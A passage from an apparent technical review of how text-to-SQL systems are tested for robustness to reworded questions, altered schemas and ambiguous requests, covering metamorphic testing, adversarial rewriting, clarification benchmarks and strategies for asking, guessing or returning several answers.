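Most of the tests so far depend on a reference query, and many reference queries are wrong. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, needs no reference because it compares a system's answers with one another. The tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then checks whether the answer stays the same.

*MT-TEQL* (Ma and Wang, 2020) explains the method with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2 but knows that $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ for every $x$. If a program returns different values for the two sides, it has a bug.

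In text-to-SQL, the tester can reword the question or reorganise the tables. Let $M(q, S)$ be the query that a system writes for question $q$ and schema $S$. Suppose $q'$ means the same as $q$, and database $D'$ holds the same facts as $D$ under a different schema $S'$. A consistent system then satisfies

$$f(M(q, S), D) = f(M(q', S), D) \quad \text{and} \quad f(M(q, S), D) = f(M(q, S'), D')$$

where $f$ again gives the result of running a query. If the shop's owner asks "How much has Ana paid?" and then "What do Ana's payments add up to?", and the system answers 65 and then 125, at least one of its queries is wrong. But a system that includes the cancelled order both times answers 125 twice and passes. The method can't detect a mistake that a system makes consistently.

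Ma and Wang's own results show how large this blind spot can be. They used 12 kinds of change to turn Spider's 1,034 development questions into 62,430 tests. One kind adds an opening phrase, so that "what is the age of all singers?" becomes "tell me what is the age of all singers?" SyntaxSQLNet, the least accurate of the five systems they tested, got 22.4% of Spider's questions right, but its query changed in only 3.2% of the tests. Another system was inconsistent just as often but got 54.9% of the questions right.

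Replacing words with synonyms caused far more inconsistency than any other change, 23.3% on average. But some of the replacements were unfair, such as changing "the sum of" to "the amount of", which can also refer to a count.

### Keeping the meaning the same

It is hard to reword a question without changing the answer. For *Dr.Spider*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to reword 100 Spider questions in five ways each, and only 270 of the 500 rewordings kept the original meaning. The researchers then had a language model write many more and filtered them with a program. SQL experts reviewed the rewordings that passed the filter and accepted 63% of them.

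The resulting benchmark has 17 kinds of change and about 15,000 pairs of examples. Nine kinds reword the question and three alter the database, for instance by renaming a column from `country` to `nation`. The other five change what the question asks for, so the query has to change too. Picard, the most accurate system in the study, correctly found the "3 youngest winners" in a tennis database, but when the question asked for 8, it looked for winners aged 8. A consistency test would miss this kind of error because it only covers changes that should make no difference.

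Chang and colleagues scored each query against a reference, which also let them detect repeated mistakes. Picard's average accuracy fell from 76.6% to 65.9%, a relative drop of 14.0%. Rewordings that kept the words for columns, values and operations barely lowered it, from 79.6% to 78.3%. The worst case was storing the same fact in another form, such as a person's age instead of their year of birth, which cut accuracy from 88.7% to 43.7%.

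### Rewordings written from the reference query

Another way to preserve a question's meaning is to generate the rewordings from the SQL. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) gave a language model the schema and reference query for each of 1,000 Spider examples and asked for ten different questions that the query would answer. The same model then wrote SQL for the questions it had generated.

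| Model | Original questions (%) | Rewordings (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5 | 69.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 66.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4 | 65.2 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 42.5 | 20.4 |

The smallest Llama model lost the most, but it may also have written the worst rewordings. Even a fluent rewording can leave out something the reference query needs. One Spider question asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries. The reworded version is "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A system has no reason to include the ID, so a sensible query omits it and fails. The researchers treat the two questions as equivalent. They relied mainly on an automatic similarity score, by which more than 98% of the rewordings were reliable.

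On other benchmarks the effect was much smaller. For BIRD questions that need no join, Llama 3.3 70B was 59.5% accurate on the original wording and 59.7% accurate on the new wording. With one join, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 52.1%, and with two it rose from 43.4% to 45.2%. On FIBEN, a financial benchmark, any difference was within the margin of error.

A likely reason is that rewordings based on the reference query can make a vague question clearer. The SPENCE study of memorised benchmarks showed that they can even reveal a code the system should have had to find itself. Unclear rewordings and unclear originals therefore affect the score in opposite directions, so the drop on Spider can't be treated as a measure of sensitivity to wording alone.

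Trying several wordings of a question can also help. With one attempt per question, GPT-4o mini wrote a correct query for 76.0% of the original questions and 67.1% of the reworded ones. With ten attempts, it wrote at least one correct query for 81.3% of questions when given the original wording each time, and for 84.6% when given ten different rewordings. A user would still need a way to tell which of the ten queries were correct.

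### Typos and translations in newer models

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM NL2SQL Robustness*, tested five newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Their benchmark, R-NL2SQL, applies about ten kinds of change to each question. The table shows how some of these changes alter the words "were the two most common causes" in a question about traffic accidents.

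| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | "wtre thv two mosb sommou causes" |
| Swapped letters | "weer the two most common causes" |
| Random capitals | "weRe tHe tWO mosT cOMmoN CAuSEs" |
| Altered word forms | "been the two most commoner causes" |
| Future tense | "will be the two most common causes" |

Other changes add or remove spaces, translate the question into Chinese, or translate it into Chinese and back.

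In the single-pass setting, accuracy fell most with keyboard typos and the two kinds of translation. Agents handled random capitals and misplaced spaces well, but lost more accuracy from translation and altered word forms. Tu and colleagues conclude that surface noise such as typos harms single-pass systems more, while changes of language and grammar harm agents more. This seems plausible, since an agent can check a misspelt name against the tables but has no similar way to check what the user meant.

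The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, however, because the two settings used different benchmarks. The single-pass systems answered 200 questions from Spider, while the agents answered 135 much harder ones from Spider 2.0, which may explain the agents' difficulties. Both sets are also small enough that a single question changes the score by 0.5 or 0.7 points. The models' answers varied between runs even at the most predictable setting, so the researchers averaged five runs.

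Some of the changes may also alter a question's meaning. For example, a question about which year *will be* different asks for a forecast, but the reference query still retrieves past data. The researchers don't report checking for this.

They also gave agents access to one, two or five unrelated databases. Accuracy fell, and it fell further when the extra databases had names similar to the right one's. A company with several sales databases would face the same problem even if every question were perfectly worded.

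### The same facts in ten designs

The consistency test also works for schemas. Kanchinadam and colleagues used it on the ten versions of a social-media database described earlier. Most of the differences between these versions come from three design choices.

The biggest choice is how to store things that are special cases of other things. On this site, a streamer is a kind of creator, and a creator is a kind of account. A question may need one detail that every account has and another that only streamers have, such as average number of viewers.

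| Design | Where the details are | What the query has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One table for all accounts | In one row, with a column for the type of account | Keep only rows of the type "streamer" |
| A table for each level | Shared details in accounts, viewer numbers in streamers | Join the tables |
| A complete table for each specific type | All in the streamers table | Read that table |

Designers can also store a list, such as a clip's available resolutions, in one cell or in a separate table. They can record a clip's creator as a foreign key in the clip's row or as a row in a separate table of links.

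Four models wrote a query for each of 15 questions under each schema, and the researchers compared the results for every pair of schemas. They repeated the experiment with a retail database, less ambiguous questions and some newer models. The table gives the average share of results that agreed.

| Model family | Social media (%) | Retail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
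| GPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

These figures also give an upper limit on accuracy. If a question has one right answer, all the correct queries for it must agree. Ten schemas make 45 pairs, so if $k$ of the ten queries are correct, at least $k(k-1)/2$ of the 45 pairs agree. GPT's 43.6% agreement on the social-media questions is about 20 pairs per question, so on average no more than 6.8 of its ten queries can have been right. The number may be much lower, because wrong queries can agree with one another and the researchers compared results on only one set of facts.

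Many of the errors came from queries that didn't account for what a table contained. One question asked how many clips users had made from each live stream. When a table linked clips to streams, Claude counted the rows in that table, which left out streams without clips. Under another design, its join correctly listed those streams with a count of zero. When one table held every kind of live content, Claude didn't filter by type and returned about 2,000 extra records. Gemini made a similar mistake when looking for the streamers who had hosted the most live streams. Its top result was a NULL host with 2,000 streams, because other kinds of live content have no host.

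Some of the disagreement has causes other than the schema. For one question, DeepSeek wrote a correct query under one design and a wrong one under another, even though the relevant tables had the same structure in both. The researchers didn't run a model several times on one schema, so they can't separate this kind of variation from the effect of the design. Queries that failed to run also lowered agreement. Ties may have contributed too, since seven of the social-media questions ask for a top 50 without a rule for choosing between creators, channels or tags with equal counts.

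For the retail database, the researchers added the conceptual design to the prompt, along with a description of how the schema stored it. Disagreement fell to about 10% overall. This suggests that the models often failed because they didn't know what the tables represented. Most companies don't have such a document, but this result gives them a reason to write one.

### When a schema changes over time

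A company normally has one schema and alters it as its needs change. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) classifies these alterations into ten types. A designer can add, remove, rename, split or merge either columns or tables. For example, a hospital might split a date of birth into year, month and day, or merge its patient and laboratory tables.

The researchers made such changes to BIRD's schemas, kept the questions the same and updated the reference queries where necessary. They then trained each of four small open-weight models twice, once on the original schemas alone and once with the altered ones added. The table shows execution accuracy for one of these models, Code Llama 7B, and for GPT-4, which they did not train further.

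| Change to the schema | Questions | Code Llama, original schemas (%) | Code Llama, varied schemas (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068 | 58 | 57 | 47 |
| Rename columns | 947 | 54 | 52 | 45 |
| Split columns | 37 | 41 | 62 | 46 |
| Merge columns | 44 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Add tables | 1,014 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| Rename tables | 1,063 | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Split tables | 824 | 38 | 46 | 47 |
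| Merge tables | 569 | 43 | 45 | 45 |

Changes to whole tables, other than renaming them, lowered accuracy the most. Splitting columns also lowered it sharply, but that change applied to only 37 questions. The results for different changes aren't strictly comparable, because each change applied to a different set of questions. This is presumably why merging columns appears to help so much.

Training on varied schemas raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points for the four models. The gains were largest for split columns (up to 24 points) and added tables (up to 19 points). Three of the four models lost 1 to 4 points on unchanged schemas.

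Part of the gain came from correcting a flaw in the ordinary training. BIRD's training prompts in this study contained only the tables each question needed, so the models learned to join every table they saw. When the researchers added irrelevant tables to these prompts and changed nothing else, Code Llama became almost as good at choosing the right tables from a longer list as the model trained on every kind of change. But it got worse at choosing tables after the other kinds of change, so training on those had some value too.

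GPT-4 did not show this pattern, and its execution accuracy barely changed. Human judges who checked its queries on samples of 200 questions found a clearer drop, from 62% correct on the original schemas to between 55% and 57% after tables were added, split or merged. Zhang and colleagues used human judges to avoid counting coincidental matches as correct.

They also tried teaching Code Llama to decline when a table or column it needed was missing. It then declined in about 84% of such cases, but also refused nearly 8% of the questions it could have answered.

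### Searching for weaknesses automatically

In all of these studies, people decided in advance which changes to try. Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Rules*, let a language model look for changes that make another model fail. Their system, SAGE, starts with questions that the target model has already answered correctly and works through these steps:

1. A generator, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, suggests three possible weaknesses for each question, such as confusing two columns.
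2. It rewrites the question and its hint, or the descriptions and example values of some columns, to exploit the suspected weakness.
3. A checker, which is the same model with a different prompt, judges whether the original answer should still be correct. SAGE discards the rewrite if not.
4. The target model writes a query for the rewritten input. If the result is wrong, SAGE summarises the failure as a general pattern and stores it.
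5. In later rounds, the generator receives the five stored patterns most relevant to each suspected weakness.

After three rounds, SAGE had found failures on an average of 77.0% of the BIRD questions and 58.5% of the Spider questions that its three target models had originally answered correctly. With a fixed list of patterns from earlier research, including Dr.Spider, the figures were 50.7% and 39.8%. The stored patterns also worked on other models. In one round, patterns from Gemma 3, a small Google model, made GPT-4o fail on 65.8% of the questions it had originally got right.

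These are worst-case figures, because a question counts as a failure if any of up to 21 rewrites causes an error. On BIRD, SAGE found one distinct failure for about every six attempts. Even that rate overstates the risk from ordinary rewording, since the rewrites were meant to cause errors.

SAGE's advantage over the fixed list may also come partly from searching longer. For Gemma 3 on BIRD, the fixed list's scores are identical to SAGE's after one round, which suggests that the fixed list had only one round. Only 10% to 11% of the failures the search found belonged to new categories.

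#### How reliable the checker is

The third step is essential. If a rewrite changes the meaning, a correct query will return a different result from the original reference, and SAGE will wrongly record a failure.

Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge 100 rewrites, and the checker matched their majority verdict 89.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 then reviewed 2,000 rewrites that the checker had approved and agreed with 93.2% of the approvals. That rate was 96.5% for rewritten questions but only 87.4% for rewritten descriptions of columns that the query needs.

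An error rate of 7% sounds small, but faulty rewrites are more likely to end up among the failures. Suppose 7% of the approved rewrites change the meaning and always cause an apparent failure, while the other 93% cause a real one 15% of the time. Then a third of the recorded failures are false:

$$\frac{0.07}{0.07 + 0.93 \times 0.15} \approx 0.33$$

The real share could be higher or lower, and the researchers could measure it by having people review only the rewrites that caused failures. The generator's instructions add to the problem because they ask it to preserve the meaning but also to introduce "ambiguity", and an ambiguous question can have more than one correct query.

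The failures may still be useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,580 of the rewrites that Gemma 3 had failed on. Its accuracy rose from 4.4% to 9.6% on SAGE's rewrites and from 42.6% to 52.9% on BIRD's ordinary development questions. They didn't train a second copy on the same number of unmodified BIRD questions, so the improvement may come from training on BIRD material in general and not from the rewrites.

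## Questions with more than one meaning

Tests that reword a question assume that it had one clear meaning to begin with, and many questions don't. If the shop's owner asks "Who is our best customer?", Ana has placed the most orders (three), Ben has paid the most in total (80), and Caro has the highest average paid order (70). Both of these queries fit the question:

```sql
-- Most orders: returns Ana
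SELECT c.name FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 1;

-- Most money paid: returns Ben
SELECT c.name FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.status = 'paid'
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name
ORDER BY SUM(o.amount) DESC LIMIT 1;
```

With `AVG` instead of `SUM`, the query returns Caro. A benchmark with a single reference query would accept only one of the three names, depending on how its annotator interpreted the question.

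### What counts as ambiguous

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, define ambiguity by counting valid queries. For a question $q$, a database $D$ and a set of hints $K$, let $V(q, D, K)$ be the set of queries that correctly answer $q$ on $D$ given $K$, with equivalent queries counted once. Then

$$|V(q, D, K)| \ge 2 \ \text{(ambiguous)}, \qquad |V(q, D, K)| = 1 \ \text{(clear)}, \qquad |V(q, D, K)| = 0 \ \text{(unanswerable)}$$

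The same question can be ambiguous in one setting and clear in another. If the hints include a rule that the best customer is the one who has paid the most, only the query that returns Ben is valid.

Sullutrone and colleagues treat two queries as different if any possible set of rows would make them return different results. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) requires different results on the actual database. The definitions disagree when two readings give the same answer only because of the current data. If Ana's second order had been for 250 instead of 25, she would be the best customer by number of orders, total paid and average order. The question would still have several meanings, but all of them would currently give the owner the same name.

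Ambiguous questions differ from difficult ones. Finding the customers who spent more every month than the month before may take a complicated query, but a better model can work it out. When a question uses a word like "best", no model can tell from the database what the owner means by it.

Vagueness is close to ambiguity, but linguists often separate the two. An ambiguous phrase has a few distinct meanings, whereas a vague word such as "recent" has no sharp boundary. The definition above covers both, because every cut-off date for "recent" gives another valid query. To clarify an ambiguous phrase, a system can list the two or three meanings for the user to choose from, but to clarify "recent" it should ask the user for a date.

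The table shows four common types.

| Type | Question for the shop | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "In which months did each customer order?" | A list of months for each customer, or only the month when all three ordered (March) |
| Attachment | "List paid orders and cancelled orders from March." | "From March" applies to both kinds (three orders) or only to the cancelled ones (all six orders) |
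| Column choice | "Which orders are from March?", if the table also had a delivery date | The order date or the delivery date |
| Vague term | "Who has ordered recently?" | Any cut-off date |

The types overlap. "Best customer" contains a vague word, but settling what it means also settles which column the query uses.

### How benchmarks create ambiguity

An unclear question is a useful test only if more than one reading makes sense for the database. "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a list per gym or the activities that all gyms share. If no two gyms have an activity in common, the second reading returns nothing, so only the first makes sense.

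Saparina and Lapata designed the databases for AMBROSIA before the questions. For scope questions, a language model proposed things that could share a common element, such as gyms and their classes, and then wrote the tables and rows so that several gyms offered yoga. The researchers discarded more than half of the proposals as unsuitable. Annotators wrote the ambiguous questions and a clear version of each reading, and every reading had to return a different, non-empty result. AMBROSIA has 1,277 ambiguous questions over 846 databases.

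The original scores are now mostly out of date. In 2024, the best model, Llama 3 70B, found every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. It also strongly favored certain readings. When it got at least one reading right, it interpreted "each" as "each one separately" more than 80% of the time and applied a phrase like "from March" to both nouns more than 97% of the time.

*PRACTIQ* (Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, 2024) makes questions ambiguous by changing the schema instead of the wording. For a Spider question about the maximum capacity of all stadiums, it replaces the `Capacity` column with separate columns for standing and seating capacity. This resembles real use, since people often ask questions without knowing what columns exist. PRACTIQ also includes ambiguous values, such as "the Chemistry teacher" when the table lists organic and physical chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet,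 the best model at the time, assigned 77.4% of all questions to the correct category out of nine.

A company can create similar tests from its own tables with *SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025). The program looks for columns with related names, such as `BagWeight` and `BagPieces`, and a language model supplies a term that covers both, such as "baggage limit". The program then writes one query for each column, and the model turns the two queries into a single question. About 700 tests cost less than $5, compared with an estimated $1,105 for a similar number of human-written ones from AMBROSIA. Four models ranked in a similar order on both sets of tests, though four is a small sample. SQUAB covers only single tables, so it can't produce questions that are ambiguous about how to join tables.

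### ABISS: deciding whether to ask

ABISS tests the whole exchange, from noticing a problem to writing the final query. Its taxonomy has eight categories, shown here with examples from a university database.

| Category | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (scope or attachment) | "Professors and students in engineering" | Ask |
| Semantic mapping | "Email", when the schema has a personal and an institutional address | Ask |
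| Vague term | "Recent courses" | Ask |
| Missing user knowledge | "My courses", when the system doesn't know who is asking | Ask |
| Conflicting knowledge | Hints that define student performance in two incompatible ways | Ask |
| Missing schema elements | Administrative staff, whom the database doesn't cover | Explain |
| Missing external knowledge | Letter grades, with no rule for converting the stored numbers | Explain |
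| Improper question | A question unrelated to the database | Explain |

ABISS classifies questions with "missing external knowledge" as unanswerable, but this is debatable because a user might know the conversion rule and could supply it if asked. BIRD-Interact, the conversational benchmark introduced earlier, deliberately withholds definitions so that the system has to ask for them.

#### Building and checking the questions

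Three large open-weight models wrote the questions, using databases from BIRD and Spider. For each ambiguous question, they also wrote two interpretations, a reference query for each interpretation, and a piece of hidden knowledge that identifies the one a particular user has in mind.

The candidates then went through ten checks. Among other things, these removed duplicates and queries that didn't run, confirmed that each question fitted its category, and tested whether supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered. In several checks the three models voted, but the vote of the model that wrote the question didn't count. An ambiguous question passed only if its two reference queries returned different results and another model, given the hidden knowledge, reached the matching result. Just over a third of the candidates survived, leaving 5,855 questions, counting each reading of an ambiguous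 question separately.

Two experts reviewed a sample of 130 questions. They judged the category correct for 90.8% and the reference query correct for 83.1%, and found both readings natural for 84.3% of the ambiguous questions. These errors add some noise to the absolute scores, but they affect the same questions for every model.

#### The simulated user

At each turn, the system under test can ask a clarifying question, write a query, or explain why it can't answer. If it asks, the three large models vote on whether its question is relevant, technical or irrelevant.

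A relevant question is about the actual ambiguity, such as "What period does 'recent' refer to?", and gets an answer based on the hidden knowledge. A technical question is about a side issue, such as the order of the rows, and gets an answer based on parts of the reference query. An irrelevant question gets a polite refusal. After three clarifying questions, the system must answer or explain. Sullutrone and colleagues checked 220 of the simulated user's turns by hand. After weighting, 94.6% of the labels were correct. They found no answer that gave away SQL or schema details.

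#### What ten models did

The researchers tested nine open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, each of which had to classify the question before the conversation. The models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. When they did detect that a question was ambiguous or unanswerable, they usually named the exact category correctly, so the hard part was detecting that the question had a problem.

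The table gives the average share of ambiguous questions for which the final query matched what the user meant.

| Condition | BIRD databases (%) | Spider databases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Told the category, but not allowed to ask | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| Allowed to ask, using its own classification | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| Allowed to ask and told the category | 64.6 | 78.9 |
| Told the intended meaning in advance | 72.4 | 84.6 |

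Every ambiguous question appears twice, once for each reading, so a system that gives the same answer both times can be right at most half the time. Systems score even lower than that when they don't ask what the user means, probably because some meanings are almost impossible to guess, such as whose courses "my courses" are.

Nearly all the benefit of telling models the correct category came from questions they had misjudged. On ambiguous questions they had called answerable, they asked for clarification in only 15% of conversations, compared with 80% when they were told the correct category. Once the simulated user had given a relevant reply, their accuracy was within three points of what they achieved when they knew the meaning in advance.

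A separate classification step can make models less likely to ask useful clarifying questions. Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were the best classifiers, but when they wrongly labelled an ambiguous question as answerable, they asked for clarification in only 0.8% and 3.0% of conversations, respectively. On ambiguous questions, models did no better with their own classification than with none.

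The models also tended to favour the same reading of a question. When at least five models each favoured one reading, 94.0% of those models favoured the same one. This is a problem for any method that treats agreement between models as a sign of correctness, including the voting that some text-to-SQL systems use to choose a query. Five models' queries may all return Ben only because the models share a bias towards total spending.

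ABISS's simulated users are more cooperative than real ones because they always know what they want, never change their minds and never give a wrong answer. ABISS also tested only one proprietary model, so the results may differ for the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Several ambiguities in one conversation

A single request is often ambiguous in more than one way. Tasks in the full BIRD-Interact set average 3.89 ambiguities each. If a system has an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four ambiguities correctly, it has a 41% chance of resolving all four correctly ($0.8^4$).

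Twelve experts created these tasks by taking clear ones and making them less clear. They replaced exact conditions with phrases such as "elderly people", left out details such as rounding, and removed entries from the documentation. In one task, a museum wants to know which artifacts "need urgent care". Urgency depends on a vulnerability score, but the documentation entry that explains how to calculate the score is missing, so the system has to ask for the formula.

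A language model playing the user might reveal the reference query if the system asks for it. Huo and colleagues therefore split the simulated user's job into two steps. The first classifies the system's question as a known ambiguity, another reasonable request or something to refuse, and the second writes a reply within those limits. Ordinary simulated users mishandled up to 67.4% of the requests they should have refused, while the two-step design mishandled as few as 2.7%. Its results also correlated more strongly with those of human users across seven systems (0.84, compared with 0.61).

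On the first part of each task, GPT-5 had the lowest success rate of the seven models in the conversational mode (14.50%) and the highest when working as an agent (29.17%). To find out why it did badly in conversation, the researchers gave it the clarification dialogues that two other models had conducted. Its success rate rose significantly, so its own questions were partly responsible for the low score. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the low scores, since the tasks also need long queries and sometimes change the database. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

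#### Users who give poor answers

*CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026) varies how helpful the user is. When asked whether "name" means customer name or product name, a user may reply "Product Name", explain the choice in a full sentence, type only "prod", or say "I don't know". On questions from Spider, GPT-5 reached 62.9% accuracy after short answers and 79.3% after full explanations. It scored 70.0% with unhelpful users, but that figure isn't comparable because the correct response in those cases appears to be to decline.

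CLARITY also measures whether a system finds the source of the ambiguity. The researchers tested AmbiSQL, a tool that looks for unclear phrases and turns them into multiple-choice questions. On Spider questions with one ambiguous column, AmbiSQL reported an ambiguity for 99.6% but correctly identified the term and its possible columns for only 57.8%. With two ambiguous columns, the figures were 100% and 20.4%, though there were fewer than 100 such questions.

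CLARITY reports near-perfect detection, whereas models in ABISS missed about half of the ambiguous questions. But the CLARITY figures cover only ambiguous questions, so a tool that flagged every question would score 100%. Without a count of false alarms on clear questions, the ABISS figures are more informative.

#### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Sometimes the answer to one question creates a new ambiguity. If the shop's owner says the best customer is the one who has paid the most, the system should next ask whether to subtract refunds. That question would not arise if the owner had meant the customer with the most orders.

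Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, built 514 conversations, each with two linked ambiguities, and tested 12 models on them. Every model asked about both ambiguities in fewer than 5% of conversations. Asking more often didn't help. Qwen2.5-72B asked something in 60.1% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 9.7%, but they asked about both ambiguities in 1.2% and 0.6%. Even after the researchers settled the first ambiguity, the models asked about the second in at most 13.8% of conversations. The models' final queries were right 26% to 36% of the time, so most of the correct answers came at least partly from guessing.

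*Beyond Correctness* (2026) likewise reports that agents often stop asking questions while ambiguities remain. Telling them to ask a fixed number of questions improved accuracy, but each extra question helped less. When agents asked two questions, most of the questions targeted real ambiguities, but asking more was an inefficient way to find the rest.

### Asking the model or comparing its queries

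A system can look for ambiguity through introspection, by asking the model to list everything unclear in the question, or through sampling, by having the model write several queries and looking for differences between them.

Sampling can reveal choices that the model makes implicitly. Suppose the owner asks how much each customer has paid, and Dan has signed up but not ordered. The wording looks clear, but a query with an ordinary `JOIN` leaves Dan out and lists three people, while one with a `LEFT JOIN`, which keeps customers without orders, lists all four.

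Liu and Erdelt (*Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, 2026) compared introspection and sampling on 300 BIRD-Interact tasks with 1,550 annotated ambiguities. For introspection, they gave the model the question, schema and documentation and told it to list every ambiguity it could find. For sampling, they asked the model for ten different SQL interpretations in one call, then had it compare them and write clarifying questions. BIRD-Interact's simulated user determined which annotated ambiguities those questions addressed.

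The table shows the share of ambiguities that each method found, as a range across three open-weight models.

| What is unclear | Introspection (%) | Sampling (%) | Both combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended operation or ranking, such as "top" | 86–95 | 74–89 | 92–97 |
| Which table or column to use | 80–91 | 56–86 | 90–97 |
| Sort direction | 58–68 | 43–53 | 61–75 |
| Type of join | 20–38 | 40–86 | 48–89 |
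| How to treat NULLs | 17–23 | 28–38 | 38–41 |
| Rounding | 5–10 | 4–15 | 9–19 |

Introspection was better at finding unclear wording, while sampling was better at finding choices about joins and NULLs. Repeating introspection ten times found more ambiguities overall but still missed more of the join choices than sampling did. Sort direction was an exception, since introspection found it more often even though it is a detail of the SQL.

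Combining one round of each method takes three model calls. The combination found 66% to 72% of all the annotated ambiguities, at least six percentage points more than either method alone. These percentages are probably too low, because the scoring counts only one ambiguity per question, even when the answer would resolve two.

Rounding shows that the model may not ask about an ambiguity even when the sampled queries differ. In 44% of the tasks where rounding was unclear, the sampled queries differed in how they handled it. In 87% of the cases where the method missed the ambiguity in those tasks, the model had asked nothing about rounding, even though it had been shown the differing queries. It may have treated rounding as a matter of presentation, which is often reasonable. In the other tasks, often none of the sampled queries rounded anything, so there was no difference between them on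 this point.

Finding more ambiguities did not lead to more correct queries. Liu and Erdelt gave the resulting questions to agents as suggestions. BIRD-Interact's reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 2 to 7 points with introspection alone and by almost the same amount with the two methods combined. The combined method produced around ten questions per task, more than the agents could ask, and the benchmark treats choices about joins and NULLs as non-critical. The extra questions could be more useful in a company where leaving out customers like Dan would matter.

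Sampled queries can also disagree for reasons other than ambiguity. A model may write ten different queries because the question is hard and most of its attempts are wrong. Conversely, all ten may agree on an ambiguous question if the model strongly prefers one reading. Liu and Erdelt reduced this second problem by asking the model for different interpretations.

### Guessing, asking or returning several answers

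Once a system has noticed an ambiguity, asking isn't always best. If a guess would be wrong with probability $p$, a wrong answer costs the user $L$, and answering a question costs $c$, then asking is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c$$

This assumes the question has only one meaning. For an order list that the owner will look at only once, $L$ is small and a guess may be fine, especially if the system states its assumption ("Ben, by total amount paid"). For a decision about who gets a large discount, the system should ask which meaning is intended.

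Needless requests for clarification can add up if most questions are clear. In the study of linked ambiguities, Qwen2.5-72B also asked for clarification on 20.0% of questions without such an ambiguity, compared with 0.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If 20 of every 100 questions were ambiguous, Qwen would, at those rates, ask for clarification on about 12 of them and on 16 of the 80 clear ones. Claude would ask about almost none of the clear questions, but about only two of the ambiguous ones. A benchmark made up mostly of ambiguous questions gives little weight to needless requests.

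The form of a clarifying question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. *AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users choose an answer from a list. If a user asks about "Fresno schools", for example, the options are the city and the county. Users can also skip a clarifying question that seems irrelevant or type an answer that isn't on the list.

A query can also return answers for several readings at once. For "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?", Dong and colleagues suggest a query that returns both the standing and the seating capacity. The shop's owner could get a table with each customer's number of orders and total paid. This works well for a few readings whose answers fit side by side, but not for "recent", which has too many possible meanings.

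*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tests a method that lists the choices a request leaves open, then returns an answer for each reading. The test used two models and 150 questions from AMBROSIA, 90 of them ambiguous. On the ambiguous questions, the method returned every reading 28.9 percentage points more often than a single answer did, with no measurable loss of precision on clear ones. If one question in five is ambiguous, the method would need 35.0 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asks clarifying questions, and 14.9 fewer than one that gives a single answer. A single answer presumably leads to extra turns because users have to come back when it is wrong.

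Returning more queries can cover more of a question's meanings, but a larger share of those queries may be wrong. When Liu and Erdelt combined introspection and sampling on AMBROSIA, the share of questions for which they found every meaning rose from 2.5% to 13.4%, but the share of returned queries that were correct fell from 45.2% to 20.9%. A user would have received about seven different results per question, most of them wrong.

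A system can also check whether the ambiguity affects the answer. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) runs the candidate queries and asks the user only about choices that change the result. It also considers possible corrections to the data, because two readings may give the same result on the stored rows but different results once someone fixes an error. In a test on AmbiQT, an older benchmark of ambiguous questions, swapping values in the data made the two readings' queries return different results in 424 of 1,206 eligible cases.

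For a one-off question, this rule avoids interruptions that wouldn't change the answer. It is riskier for a query the owner wants to save. If Ana leads on both orders and spending this month, the system won't ask which one "best" means, but next month a different person could lead on each.

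## False assumptions, missing information and misleading hints

Asking the user what they meant helps when one of the possible readings is right. Some requests have no right reading, because the shop's owner wants something the database can't supply or assumes something false. A good question may also come with a misleading hint.

| Problem | The owner's request | What is wrong | Wrong answer that looks right |
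|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question | "How many orders will we get in April?" | The database holds only past orders | 3, the number of orders in March |
| Flawed premise | "Which paid orders from March were cancelled?" | Each order has one status, so none can be both | Orders 3, 5 and 6, each either paid or cancelled |
| Wrong hint | "How much have customers paid?", with the hint "paid means the sum of `amount`" | The sum includes order 3, which Ana cancelled | 275 instead of 215 |

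False assumptions and missing information overlap. "How much have our premium members paid?" cannot be answered because the shop keeps no record of membership, and the question wrongly assumes that it does. A question with a misleading hint, however, has a correct answer, and the system should give it despite the hint.

In each case a model can produce a result by quietly changing the request. For the question about March, it might write:

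```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders
WHERE status IN ('paid', 'cancelled')
  AND strftime('%Y-%m', order_date) = '2026-03';
```

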